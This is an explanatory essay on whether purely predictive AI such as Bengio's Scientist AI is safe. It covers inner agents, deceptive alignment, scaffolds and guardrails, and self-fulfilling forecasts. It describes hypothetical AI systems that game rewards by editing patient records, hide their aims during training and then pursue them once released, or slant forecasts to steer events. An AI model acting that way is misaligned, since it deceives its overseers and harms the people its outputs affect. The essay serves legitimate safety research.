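# Can an AI system that only predicts be dangerous in combination with people or planning programs?

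## What is an AI system that only predicts, and why expect it to be safe?

A predictive AI system takes in information and outputs probabilities, such as how likely a statement is to be true or how likely a word is to come next in a text. Since at least 2012, people who work on AI safety have asked whether such a system would stay safe if it became far more capable than any human expert. Some, most prominently the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, think it could, provided its developers train it only for accuracy. Others argue that the danger returns as soon as somebody chooses the questions and acts on the answers.

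Suppose a hospital has three drugs for a lung infection. One AI system reads a patient's records, reports that drug A has a 70% chance of curing the patient, drug B 40% and drug C 15%, and does nothing else. A second system earns a reward each time a patient recovers, and it can order drugs, write to doctors and change treatment plans. The second system may well do a lot of good. But it could also earn its reward by steering the sickest patients to another hospital or editing records to show recoveries, and the reward doesn't penalize either action.

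A *predictor* takes in information and outputs probabilities or samples of what is true or what comes next, and its developers trained it only for accuracy. An *agent* is a system whose training or programming selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about. A *planner* compares possible actions by their forecast results and picks one. For example, if a predictor estimates the chance that each of three drugs will cure a patient, a short program that orders the drug with the highest chance is a planner, and so is a doctor who does the same by hand. A *combination* is a predictor together with the person or program that chooses its questions and acts on its answers. *Optimiser* is the broadest term, covering any process that reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not it is a single agent. A hospital ward where nearly everyone goes home cured would qualify,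 however the software and staff divide the work.

### Training for accuracy

Training starts with records whose outcomes are known. For the drug predictor, each record holds a patient's details, the drug and whether the patient recovered. The system is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It receives the details and the drug but not the outcome, and outputs a probability for each possible outcome. A formula computes a penalty by comparing those probabilities with what happened. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to the next record. Language models begin their training in the same way, except that each record is a piece of text and the outcome is the next word.

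A standard penalty is the log score: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the ending that occurred. Say that 7 out of 10 patients with certain symptoms recover on drug A. Three possible reports would fare like this:

| Reported chance of recovery | Penalty if the patient recovers | Penalty if not | Average over the 10 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
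| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |

The system gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true frequency. If the true frequency is p and the system reports q, the average penalty is −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], which is smallest at q = p. Raising the number to please the drug's maker or lowering it to look cautious increases the average penalty.

The formula has no term for anything that happens after the network makes a forecast. The patients in the records recovered or died before training began, and no output can change that, so training cannot favour one version of the network because a doctor read its forecast and responded in a desirable way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of training consequence-invariant, meaning that the real-world effects of a model's answers never influence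 which model the process selects. Under this rule, developers may not choose between two half-finished versions by how well each did in use, and observations made after release may enter only as ordinary records in the data for a new training run.

A network trained on raw web text learns what people write, including many false things. If the internet filled up with pages calling the Earth flat, a network trained on them would call it flat too, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI*. They propose rewriting the training data so that each claim carries its source (someone wrote, at such a time, that the Earth is flat) and leaving the system to infer whether the claim is true. A system that predicts text and one that predicts facts are both predictors, but most users want to know the facts.

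### The argument that a predictor is safe

In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous power-seeking by an AI system comes from pursuing outcomes.
2. A predictor pursues no outcomes.
3. So a predictor has no reason to deceive people, resist shutdown or gather resources.

The first premise rests on the idea of instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal. A system rewarded for recoveries will collect more reward if it stays switched on, controls more money and computing power, and keeps anyone from interfering. Bengio and colleagues describe self-preservation and power-seeking as near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimisation, citing theoretical work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others.

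That literature supports only the claim that goals tend to produce power-seeking. The safety argument needs the converse, that power-seeking doesn't arise without goals, which is less well supported. A network that has learned to continue human text may reproduce the scheming of the people who wrote it, because scheming is a likely continuation of that sort of text. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training on next-word prediction may lead a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and relabelling claims with their sources is partly a defence against this.

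The second premise, that a system trained only for accuracy pursues no outcomes, is not true by definition, because the way developers train a system doesn't guarantee how it will behave. It is at least possible for a system to predict without preferring any outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a simulator that runs on the laws of physics, where gravity pulls the apple down in the same way whoever is asleep under the tree. A system can likewise forecast a liar's next lie without lying. But a given training run may not produce such a system. Bengio's group therefore tries to prove that training will do so, with a theorem that bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor under stated assumptions about training.

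If both premises hold, the argument for safety does not depend on the predictor being weak. Most AI systems get better at finding loopholes in their instructions as they become more capable. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect the opposite for their design, because more computing power should bring its answers closer to the single correct probability for each question.

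### Three pillars of agency

That 2025 paper introduced Bengio's Scientist AI design. It divides agency into three "pillars", which a system can have to different degrees. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, may have intelligence and strong preferences but has no affordances.

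The design pursues intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness. It limits affordances because the predictor can only output a probability, and ideally there is just one right probability to output. It limits goal-directedness by training the predictor with the log score. According to Bengio and colleagues, a classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) trained this way has no goal, but one whose developers count errors on one category double does have a preference. In the drug example, doubling the weight on recoveries would move the best-scoring report from 70% to about 82%. This slants the report, but it is less clear that it gives the system a goal, since the system still does nothing to make patients recover. The example may stretch the definition a bit.

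Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the dangers they describe require all three pillars, so removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control; they restrict two for redundancy. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in 2026 that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. This weaker claim seems wiser, because other people can put back both of the pillars that the design limits. For example, the doctor who reads the three percentages can act on them and wants the patient to live. The 2025 paper also describes how a user could turn the predictor into an agent, on purpose or by accident, with a *scaffold*, which is program code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. It queries the predictor about what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, feeds in the result and repeats. Bengio's group proposes to run a second copy of the predictor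 as a *guardrail*, a check that withholds an answer when its forecast risk of harm is too high. Their 2026 safety proof covers only the predictor on its own, not deliberate misuse or the safety of scaffolds built on top of it.

### From tool AI to Scientist AI

The idea predates Bengio's programme. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He argued that it had overlooked AI that works like Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user, who can ignore the suggestion. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) defined a *tool AI* as a system that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then summarises the calculation for a person,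 including likely side effects and the next-best options. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought it a "category error" to describe a tool AI as wanting anything, and saw no reason to expect it to deceive.

Karnofsky's tool does more than predict. It also searches for the best action, so it amounts to a predictor plus most of a planner, with only the final step of acting left to a person. Stuart Armstrong criticized this design in a reply, *Tools versus agents* (2012). He argued that a powerful plan would be a string of payments, emails and computer commands, and that no reader could tell unaided whether it would cure everyone or kill everyone. People would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the program's summary. If the program scores its summaries by how people react to them, it could rank a horrible plan highest because its description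 is appealing. Armstrong concluded that tools were only slightly safer than agents. A program that never scores its summaries by people's reactions has no such incentive to make bad plans sound appealing, but readers still could not judge the commands unaided.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later extended the idea from single programs to an economy of them. In his services model, advanced AI arrives as many bounded services, including the service of developing new ones. A translation service, for example, takes in text, returns a translation, and is then finished. A superb translation system might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but training it for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on the passage it is translating, and the task gives it no use for self-preservation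 or accumulating resources. In response to worries like Armstrong's, Drexler argues that developers can optimise a planning service for the quality of its advice without optimising it to get that advice accepted. He lists the empowerment of bad actors among the risks that the services model leaves open.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the idea. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), he launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The governments of Canada and Germany added CAN$300 million in September 2026, as The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Earlier work on *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions, had mostly imagined confining a finished superintelligence that had its own goals. LawZero wants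 to keep such goals from forming. It is still building its system, Scientist AI, so the case for it is so far a case for a design. When the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, LawZero (2026) earmarked them for training and evaluating core components. The theory paper from the same month lists requirements for the step that attaches sources to claims, but gives no finished algorithm for it.

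### Today's models are not pure predictors

Karnofsky argued that people should picture advanced AI as tool AI by default. The industry instead moved toward agents, roughly as the writer Gwern had predicted. The retrospective *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) recounts Gwern's reply that AIs confined to pure computation would be less intelligent and less efficient.

The leading commercial models of late 2026 start out as predictors but do not stay predictors. Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes two stages of training. Developers first pretrain a model to imitate human text, along with related images and video. Then they train it by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward chains of reasoning that reach checkable right answers, the completion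 of tasks with software tools and other people, and behaviour that human raters, or AI systems standing in for them, approve of. Companies openly say they want more than accuracy from this training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a long description of the values it intends Claude to have and states that the document plays a crucial role in training.

After the second stage, a model's outputs depend a good deal on what its outputs achieved during training, which makes the model an agent in the sense defined above. OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of AI agents had broken into the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is alarming evidence about agents, but it is little evidence that a system that only predicts is dangerous. Likewise, a sound proof that pure predictors are harmless would not show that the chatbots and coding agents now in use are safe.

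Arguments about predictors often combine three separate claims. The first is that the predictor itself has goals, meaning that its forecasts lean towards some outcome it was never asked to favour. The second is that the predictor and its user are powerful together. The third is that nobody can stop or redirect the combination any longer. If a poisoner asks a hospital's predictor which mixture of drugs would kill without leaving a trace, the combination may be powerful enough to do harm, even though the predictor has no goals and the poisoner remains in control. If the hospital instead comes to depend on an automatic ordering program that nobody dares to switch off, people may be losing control even though the predictor inside it has no goals.

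## Can training for prediction alone produce a system with goals of its own?

Training for accuracy does not reward a network for changing the world, but it also does not restrict how the network reaches its answers. Two networks that output the same probabilities for every training record get the same penalty. One of them could contain a part that plans towards an aim of its own and predicts well only because that serves the aim for now. For example, a hospital's drug predictor might forecast every recorded case correctly, then begin to underestimate the side effects of one company's drugs after a year in use. The developers could not use the old records to tell it from a predictor without such an aim that had the same score.

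An *inner agent* is a part of a network that selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about, although the developers trained the whole network only for accuracy. Researchers often call it a mesa-optimizer, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Nobody has proved that prediction training can't produce an inner agent. But the best-known stories in which it does all have weak steps, and Bengio's design should make inner agents even rarer if several unmeasured assumptions hold.

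### The argument from good imitation

Michael Cohen of Berkeley and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind think the worry is mostly misplaced. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025), they consider a predictor that learns from records of human behaviour and outputs what a person would do next, such as a network trained only to continue human text.

They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would let humanity die out. A system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. Training for imitation pushes a network away from any behaviour that sets it apart from people, which would include wiping out humanity. So anyone who predicts that outcome needs to defend every step leading to it.

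This argument puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it covers less than it seems to. One reason nobody has taken over the world is that nobody has had the means, so history is a poor guide to what people would do with abilities far beyond any human's. The argument also addresses only extinction, and a system that accurately imitated an ordinary fraudster could still do a lot of damage.

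Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. They call these the attention director, Cartesian demon, simplicity of optimality, character destiny, rational subroutine and deceptive alignment arguments.

### The attention director

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, put forward the attention director argument in 2008. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement it has five steps:

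1. Learning to imitate people means learning to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires choices about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those choices must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is first to gain complete control over humanity, if possible, and turn all available resources to the goal.
5. The part of the network that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

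Cohen and Hutter reject step 5. They also think "most" in step 4 is too loose, because the goal of getting one prediction right ends as soon as the system outputs the prediction.

Their case against step 5 starts from the fact that anything that pursues a goal needs a model of what its choices do. In a narrow model, a choice about attention affects only the current calculation, and its effects end when the prediction appears. In a wide model, the same choice also changes a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a running calculation affects nothing outside until it outputs a result. Leaks are possible, for example if a calculation pushes the hardware outside its specifications, but an attention director with the narrow model would have no reason to look for one. The narrow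 model, which doesn't include options such as seizing a data centre, is also simpler, so training should favour it.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a network doesn't get the wide model just by learning to predict people, even though that already requires a detailed model of Earth, including the computer. A model for making choices must also cover choices that never happen. To decide between attending to a patient's age and attending to her weight, the network has to work out what would follow from each, though it will only do one. A model of Earth as it is contains only the choice that occurs. Connecting hypothetical choices to one particular computer inside the model takes extra machinery that has never improved a prediction.

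This is convincing about what training rewards, but less so about how much the two models differ. A network that can forecast how a server would respond to different programs already has most of what it needs, and would only have to link one such server to itself. In the online discussion of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter thought a sufficiently powerful system was pretty likely to form hypotheses about itself. Still, a link that doesn't improve accuracy would have to arise by accident, and Yudkowsky's argument requires it to arise almost every time.

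### The Cartesian demon

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility in 2016. It doesn't need an inner agent at all, because the trouble comes from one of the hypotheses that an ideal predictor would consider. The name refers to Descartes' worry that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences. The steps are:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
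2. To predict a complex world well, a system must treat many complex explanations as possible.
3. It gives more weight to explanations that reproduce the past data.
4. Some accurate explanations run as follows: intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast these data, in case they were living inside the simulation of a predictor that was trying to match exactly these data.
5. By choosing broadcasts at random, such beings could hit on the exact data by luck.
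6. They would have a motive. Broadcasting could be cheap, and a predictor that took them seriously would copy their later broadcasts too, including a few well-timed "mistakes" that lead people here to build an AI that serves the beings.
7. "Intelligent beings promote their interests" is a simple idea, so the predictor should give this explanation real weight.
8. A predictor that does so will output the mistakes, and the beings gain control.

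Christiano says only that this might be correct. Cohen and Hutter agree that the hypothesis is coherent, but deny that it would get much weight. The beings are supposed to broadcast data from randomly chosen worlds that are important and easy to exploit. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a hypothesis that leaves the beings out, in which the data simply come from a randomly chosen world that is important and easy to exploit. Both hypotheses must still specify which world it is and where in it somebody recorded the data. Including the beings doesn't shorten that specification, and describing them makes the hypothesis longer.

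Ideal predictors of this kind usually halve a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. If describing the beings took 100 extra bits (an invented figure), the hypothesis that includes them would start with about 10<sup>30</sup> times less weight than the one without them. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, people should accept it for their own lives too.

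A defender might say that the beings can work out which worlds are exploitable, while the version without beings has to specify them. Cohen and Hutter answer that intelligence alone wouldn't lead anyone to run such a scheme. The beings would also have to be undeterred by the resources it would take, its likely futility and the impossibility of checking whether it worked. That seems right, but nobody has written out either hypothesis and counted the bits. Cohen and Christiano debated the point in 2021, and Cohen and Hutter report that they have since struggled to clarify the remaining disagreement.

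### Deceptive alignment and the other three arguments

Hubinger's 2019 paper describes the scenario closest to the drug predictor that changes its behaviour after a year. Suppose an inner agent has a long-term aim and a correct picture of its situation: it runs on a machine on Earth, training will alter it if it imitates people badly, and its outputs will have real effects after release. It would then imitate people well throughout training, to keep its aim intact, and pursue that aim once released.

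Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger's examples come from reinforcement learning, and that his paper claims only that this could happen. They also make two objections. One is that training keeps a part of a network because it helps with the current prediction, and an inner agent's belief that the world continues after the next training adjustment doesn't help with that.

The other argument concerns whether the inner agent could protect itself from being changed by training. The network must also contain a part that does the actual imitating, and during training the inner agent only approves that part's output. "A rock could do that," Cohen and Hutter write, so training should replace the agent with something that always approves, or use its parameters for something more useful. The agent can't prevent this, because doing anything other than approving would worsen the score and lead training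 to make larger changes. Cohen and Hutter concede that the argument isn't conclusive. It depends on how engineers lay out the network, and it gets more complicated when the imitator and the agent share parameters.

The remaining three arguments are easier to answer:

- **Simplicity of optimality** (David Krueger, 2019). "Achieve X as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a network may learn the simpler one. But it has to fit all of its data, and no human in the data has ever taken over the world just to be sure of achieving X.
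- **Rational subroutine** (Yudkowsky, 2023). A network that can simulate people making plans must contain the ability to plan. True, but a simulated plan to order computer parts leaves the network as a prediction about somebody's emails. Nothing inside the network sends the emails.
- **Character destiny** (Gwern Branwen, 2022). A network might continue its text as though it were the origin story of a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author's story wouldn't contain a plan that works in the real world.

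None of this applies to a predictor that developers then train by reinforcement learning. Companies commonly penalize the resulting agent for straying too far from the original predictor. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025), by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Stuart Russell, shows that this penalty doesn't reliably control the agent when the original is a Bayesian predictor.

Another participant in the discussion of the 2025 proposal described training methods as a spectrum. At the top, developers train a system on a company's share price, with many actions a second over several years. Reinforcement learning for today's language models is well below that, and training that scores only the output is at the bottom. A competent system trained on the share price is almost certain to be a powerful agent. A competent system trained only on output scores could become an agent by accident,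 but it is hard to see why this would be as likely.

### Learning from claims without imitating them

Even if all six replies succeed, someone may think of a seventh story. Bengio, Cohen and their colleagues therefore try to bound the danger from every such story at once in their July 2026 paper. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his route to an honest system requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

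The data processing is the relabelling step described earlier, which attaches a source to each claim. Only direct measurements, actual program outputs, and proven statements go in as plain facts.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible causes for each record. When someone claims X, the proposed causes must include "X is true" and may also include others, such as "the author is selling something". The predictor gives each proposed cause a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities by how well they account for the data. This trains the predictor to judge truth even in fields with few direct measurements. Users can then ask whether X is true, rather than what a person would write about X.

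The relabelling also guards against imitated human drives in the same way. A network that learns from marked records has to explain why a man afraid of dying wrote his memoir, instead of continuing the memoir in the first person. Training also starts from random numbers instead of an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a random network is very unlikely to contain a coherent goal, since pursuing one takes many coordinated choices.

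### The target: a Bayesian posterior

Training is meant to produce the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that follows from some starting beliefs and all the data. Suppose doctors have two theories of an infection. If it is bacterial, a drug cures 90% of patients, and if it is viral, the drug cures 20%. The system starts by giving each theory a probability of 50%. The recorded cases are three times as probable under the bacterial theory, so its probability rises to 75% and that of the viral theory falls to 25%. The predicted chance that the drug will cure a new patient is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20%, or 72.5%.

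Scientist AI is meant to do the same with every causal theory that anyone could write in words, mathematics or code, giving shorter theories more starting weight. No computer can do this exactly, so the network only approximates it. The training penalty is zero if the network matches the posterior on every question, and above zero otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the starting beliefs and the data, not on what anyone might do with the answers. An honest answer can still be wrong if there is too little data.

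### Training that ignores consequences

In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explained that consequence-invariant training has to ignore future prediction errors along with other effects. If training lowered the errors the system would make after release, a network could score better by biasing its forecasts so that engineers gave it more computing power. Training must also not reward effects that the network merely anticipates.

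The 2026 paper expresses this as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the starting beliefs, given the past, then swapping them throughout should not change at all how training that ignores consequences runs.

In one example from the paper, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the system's own forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number towards +5. But if it has to treat up and down symmetrically, and its forecasts push the number up from +2, they must push it down from −2, away from +5. Such a predictor can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, though it could steer it to zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The symmetry therefore rules out some kinds of steering but permits others. Bengio and colleagues admit that their formal requirement is strong and hard to test from a system's outputs.

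In their reply to the attention director argument, Cohen and Hutter say the network has no use for a model of how its own workings affect the world. That is in some tension with the plan for Scientist AI, whose developers would deliberately train it to forecast what happens after it releases an answer, because its safety checks need such forecasts. The network would then already have much of that knowledge, so the defence has to rest on training never giving it a reason to use the knowledge to steer events.

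### The bound on dangerous predictors

The theorem's definition of danger starts with a harmful event that the designers name, such as the system escaping human oversight. Each predictor is released behind a *guardrail* that withholds risky answers. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing it this way would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set threshold, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so going from a 1% chance to a 2% chance is a rise of about 0.7.

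Next, sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training penalty, so that each band holds predictors that are about equally accurate. Two quantities matter:

- **R_shell** is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst band before any training, when the network's numbers are still random.
- **C_bad** is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any band.

Under the theorem, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell at every step of training. With invented numbers, if R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad were also a billion, the limit would be 1, which gives no protection.

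The total probability of danger is the sum, over all bands, of the chance that training lands in a band times the share of that band that is dangerous. By definition, that share is never more than C_bad × R_shell. Because the chances of landing in the various bands add up to 1, the total can't be more than C_bad × R_shell either.

The difficulty is showing that the two factors are small. For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio makes the same point in his talk with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good, the probability of playing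 100 good moves in a row at random is 10<sup>−200</sup>.

Those figures depend almost entirely on the errors being independent. Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single flaw could produce all of the errors together. If one predictor in a million had learned to rate any friendly message as safe, the dangerous share might be nearer one in a million than 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues respond that such a broad flaw would raise the predictor's penalty and move it to another band. However, R_shell is the share in the *worst* band, so moving flawed predictors to other bands doesn't by itself make it small. The paper's appendix has a sharper version that weights each band by how often training lands there.

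Even if dangerous predictors are rare, training could still find them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them because the penalty leads it to them. So a lot depends on C_bad. The argument here is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that leads towards dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would be a coincidence. That is plausible, but such a coincidence isn't far-fetched. If a part that makes plans also improves forecasts, as the attention director argument supposes, then training for accuracy favours networks with planning parts, and some of those networks may be dangerous.

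### What is proved and what is assumed

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is unaffected by swapping equally likely futures | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, once one grants that C_bad exists |
| C_bad is small | Argued from consequence-invariant training |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the need for coordinated errors |
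| The network gives factual questions their intended meaning | Assumed, with proposed tests |
| The ideal posterior is itself safe behind its guardrail | Assumed; developers must check it for each use |

Nobody has measured R_shell or C_bad, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. The paper does propose a way to test the optimistic claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could train many networks, group them by penalty and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Random networks almost never predict well, so nobody can collect a fair sample of accurate untrained ones. Experimenters also can't test the full design yet, because the source-marking step is unfinished.

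The assumption about meaning worries Bengio too. When someone at his 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the network's factual statements would drift. He suggested testing whether the statements still mean what they would to an ordinary language model. The 2026 paper also leaves open that a network might hold knowledge it never expresses in words. An inner agent could in principle exist within that unexpressed knowledge, giving sensible explanations while slanting the answers that matter for safety. The bound is supposed to cover this case too, since the slanted answers would have to form a coordinated pattern.

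The last row of the table covers Christiano's demon. If the ideal posterior gave real weight to hostile beings, getting closer to it would make the predictor worse, and more computing power wouldn't help. Bengio and colleagues reply that an explanation involving such beings would show up when people query the system. They add that a posterior that gave these beings real weight would assign higher probabilities to harm, so the system would withhold more answers. These replies are less reassuring about Christiano's beings, whose plan depends on supplying false forecasts at chosen moments. Cohen and Hutter's point about description length is the better defence against them.

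### Can the predictor choose between theories?

A commenter on the 2025 proposal raised another problem. Several models of the world may fit the data equally well, and each may give consistent answers to every question. A superintelligent system might then pick whichever model leads to the results it prefers, and people couldn't tell that it was choosing.

Fornasiere and colleagues answer that the system is supposed to average over rival theories rather than choose between them. In the infection example, the correct answer is 72.5%. Training penalizes a predictor that settles on the bacterial theory and says 90%, or on the viral theory and says 20%. This answers the objection for a perfect Bayesian predictor, but not fully for a real network, because training barely penalizes slanted answers to questions it rarely covers. One patient's recovery also wouldn't show whether the right forecast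 was 72.5% or 90%. The designers try to limit this problem by requiring that safety questions make up a definite share of training.

The people who set the starting beliefs also have some of the freedom. If two theories fit the data equally well, those beliefs alone determine how much weight each theory gets. Bengio and colleagues want these beliefs to be broad and neutral, but their proof doesn't cover the possibility that somebody rigs them.

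The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further, arguing that no amount of passively observed data can show what causes what without added assumptions or actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The objection is also weaker because Scientist AI's data would include experiments that people have already run, such as randomised drug trials, which are actions whose results anyone can read. Where no such trial exists, an honest predictor should report that it is unsure, which makes it less useful but doesn't give it a goal.

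### What the proof leaves out

LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper covers only the predictor's own hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or the safety of scaffolds.

The theorem also doesn't cover all accidental errors, because it bounds only harms that need many errors or very large ones. If a hospital's records contain no pregnant patients, its predictor may report that a drug is safe for a pregnant woman when it will injure her baby. One such error can be fatal without any coordination. The paper also excludes hostile inputs that trick the system, and cases where several such predictors interact.

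The theorem does not cover scaffolds, which matters even if every assumption holds and the drug predictor has no goals. If the hospital connects the predictor to a program that orders whichever drug will most reduce next month's costs, the theorem guarantees nothing about what the two will do together.

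## Can honest forecasts steer events when people act on them?

The simplest combination consists only of a forecaster and people who believe it. Suppose a trusted AI system publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run this month. If it announces 5%, depositors leave their savings where they are, and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 95%, they rush to withdraw, and the chance really is 95%. Either forecast would be honest and accurate, but the bank would probably survive only if the system announced 5%.

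A prediction is *performative* if announcing it changes the thing it predicts. A forecast is a *fixed point* if it is accurate once announced. A rain forecast isn't performative, because announcing it doesn't affect the weather. The bank-run forecast is performative and has fixed points at 5% and 95%. Since both would be accurate once announced, something other than accuracy must determine which one the system gives. That could be a rule somebody wrote, the number the system happened to start from, or possibly an aim of the system's own.

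### One example worked through

Suppose a newspaper's AI system publishes the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry that week. Drivers who expect a shortage fill up early, which makes a shortage more likely. If they hear a forecast of zero, or no forecast, the chance is 30%, and every 10 percentage points in the forecast add 5 to it. So if the paper announces p, the true chance is 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecast equals the true chance only at p = 0.6, which is the single fixed point.

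Suppose the developers score each forecast by squared error. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the shortage happens and p² if it doesn't. If q is the true chance of a shortage, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², or q − 2pq + p². Substituting q = 0.3 + 0.5p cancels the p² terms and leaves 0.30 − 0.10p.

| Announced chance | True chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.27 |
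| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Announcing a 100% chance of a shortage scores better than any other forecast, including the accurate one, even though the true chance is then only 80%. The forecaster gains more by making a shortage likely than it loses by exaggerating. The log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, but the best announcement is still an exaggeration, at about 82% when the true chance is about 71%. A system that learns from such scores is no longer a pure predictor, because its training selects announcements partly for their effect on drivers.

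The result is different if developers repeatedly refit the forecaster to past data. Before the paper printed any forecasts, shortages happened in 30% of weeks, so the system first announces 30%. Shortages then happen in 45% of weeks, so after refitting it announces 45%, then 52.5%, then 56.25%. Each refit halves the remaining gap to 60%, the level at which the forecast is accurate. The procedure never compares the effects of different announcements, but the town ends up with shortages in 60% of weeks, twice the rate without forecasts.

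### Would a better scoring rule help?

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only an honest report gets the best expected score when reports can't affect the outcome. Squared error and the log score are both strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines whether another strictly proper rule would lead an expert to report fixed points when reports do affect the outcome. The paper assumes that the expert, human or AI, knows how the true probabilities respond to each possible report and picks the report with the best expected score.

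Strictly proper scoring rules generally don't make the best-scoring report a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the true probabilities after people react to it. For every such rule and every fixed point that gives each outcome some chance, there is a world where this is the only fixed point and yet another report scores better. This holds even if changing the report always changes the true probabilities by a smaller amount. Now suppose the world's response to reports is random but smooth, with no single response having a positive probability, and the scoring rule is also smooth. Then, with probability 1, no best-scoring report is a fixed point, except possibly reports that give some outcome a chance of exactly zero.

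For yes-or-no questions, if the designers know a limit on how strongly a report can influence the outcome, they can build a scoring rule that keeps the expert's error as small as they like. However, such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI system trained this way might forecast much worse where the stakes are low. With three outcomes, the designers can no longer make the error as small as they like. When the report's influence is weak, the smallest error they can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

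When a yes-or-no forecast is scored by squared error, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability can't exceed half the slope of the response. In the petrol example, that limit is 25 percentage points and the actual gap is 20. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities. Those worlds were random matrices, so the average is weak evidence of how strongly real readers respond to forecasts.

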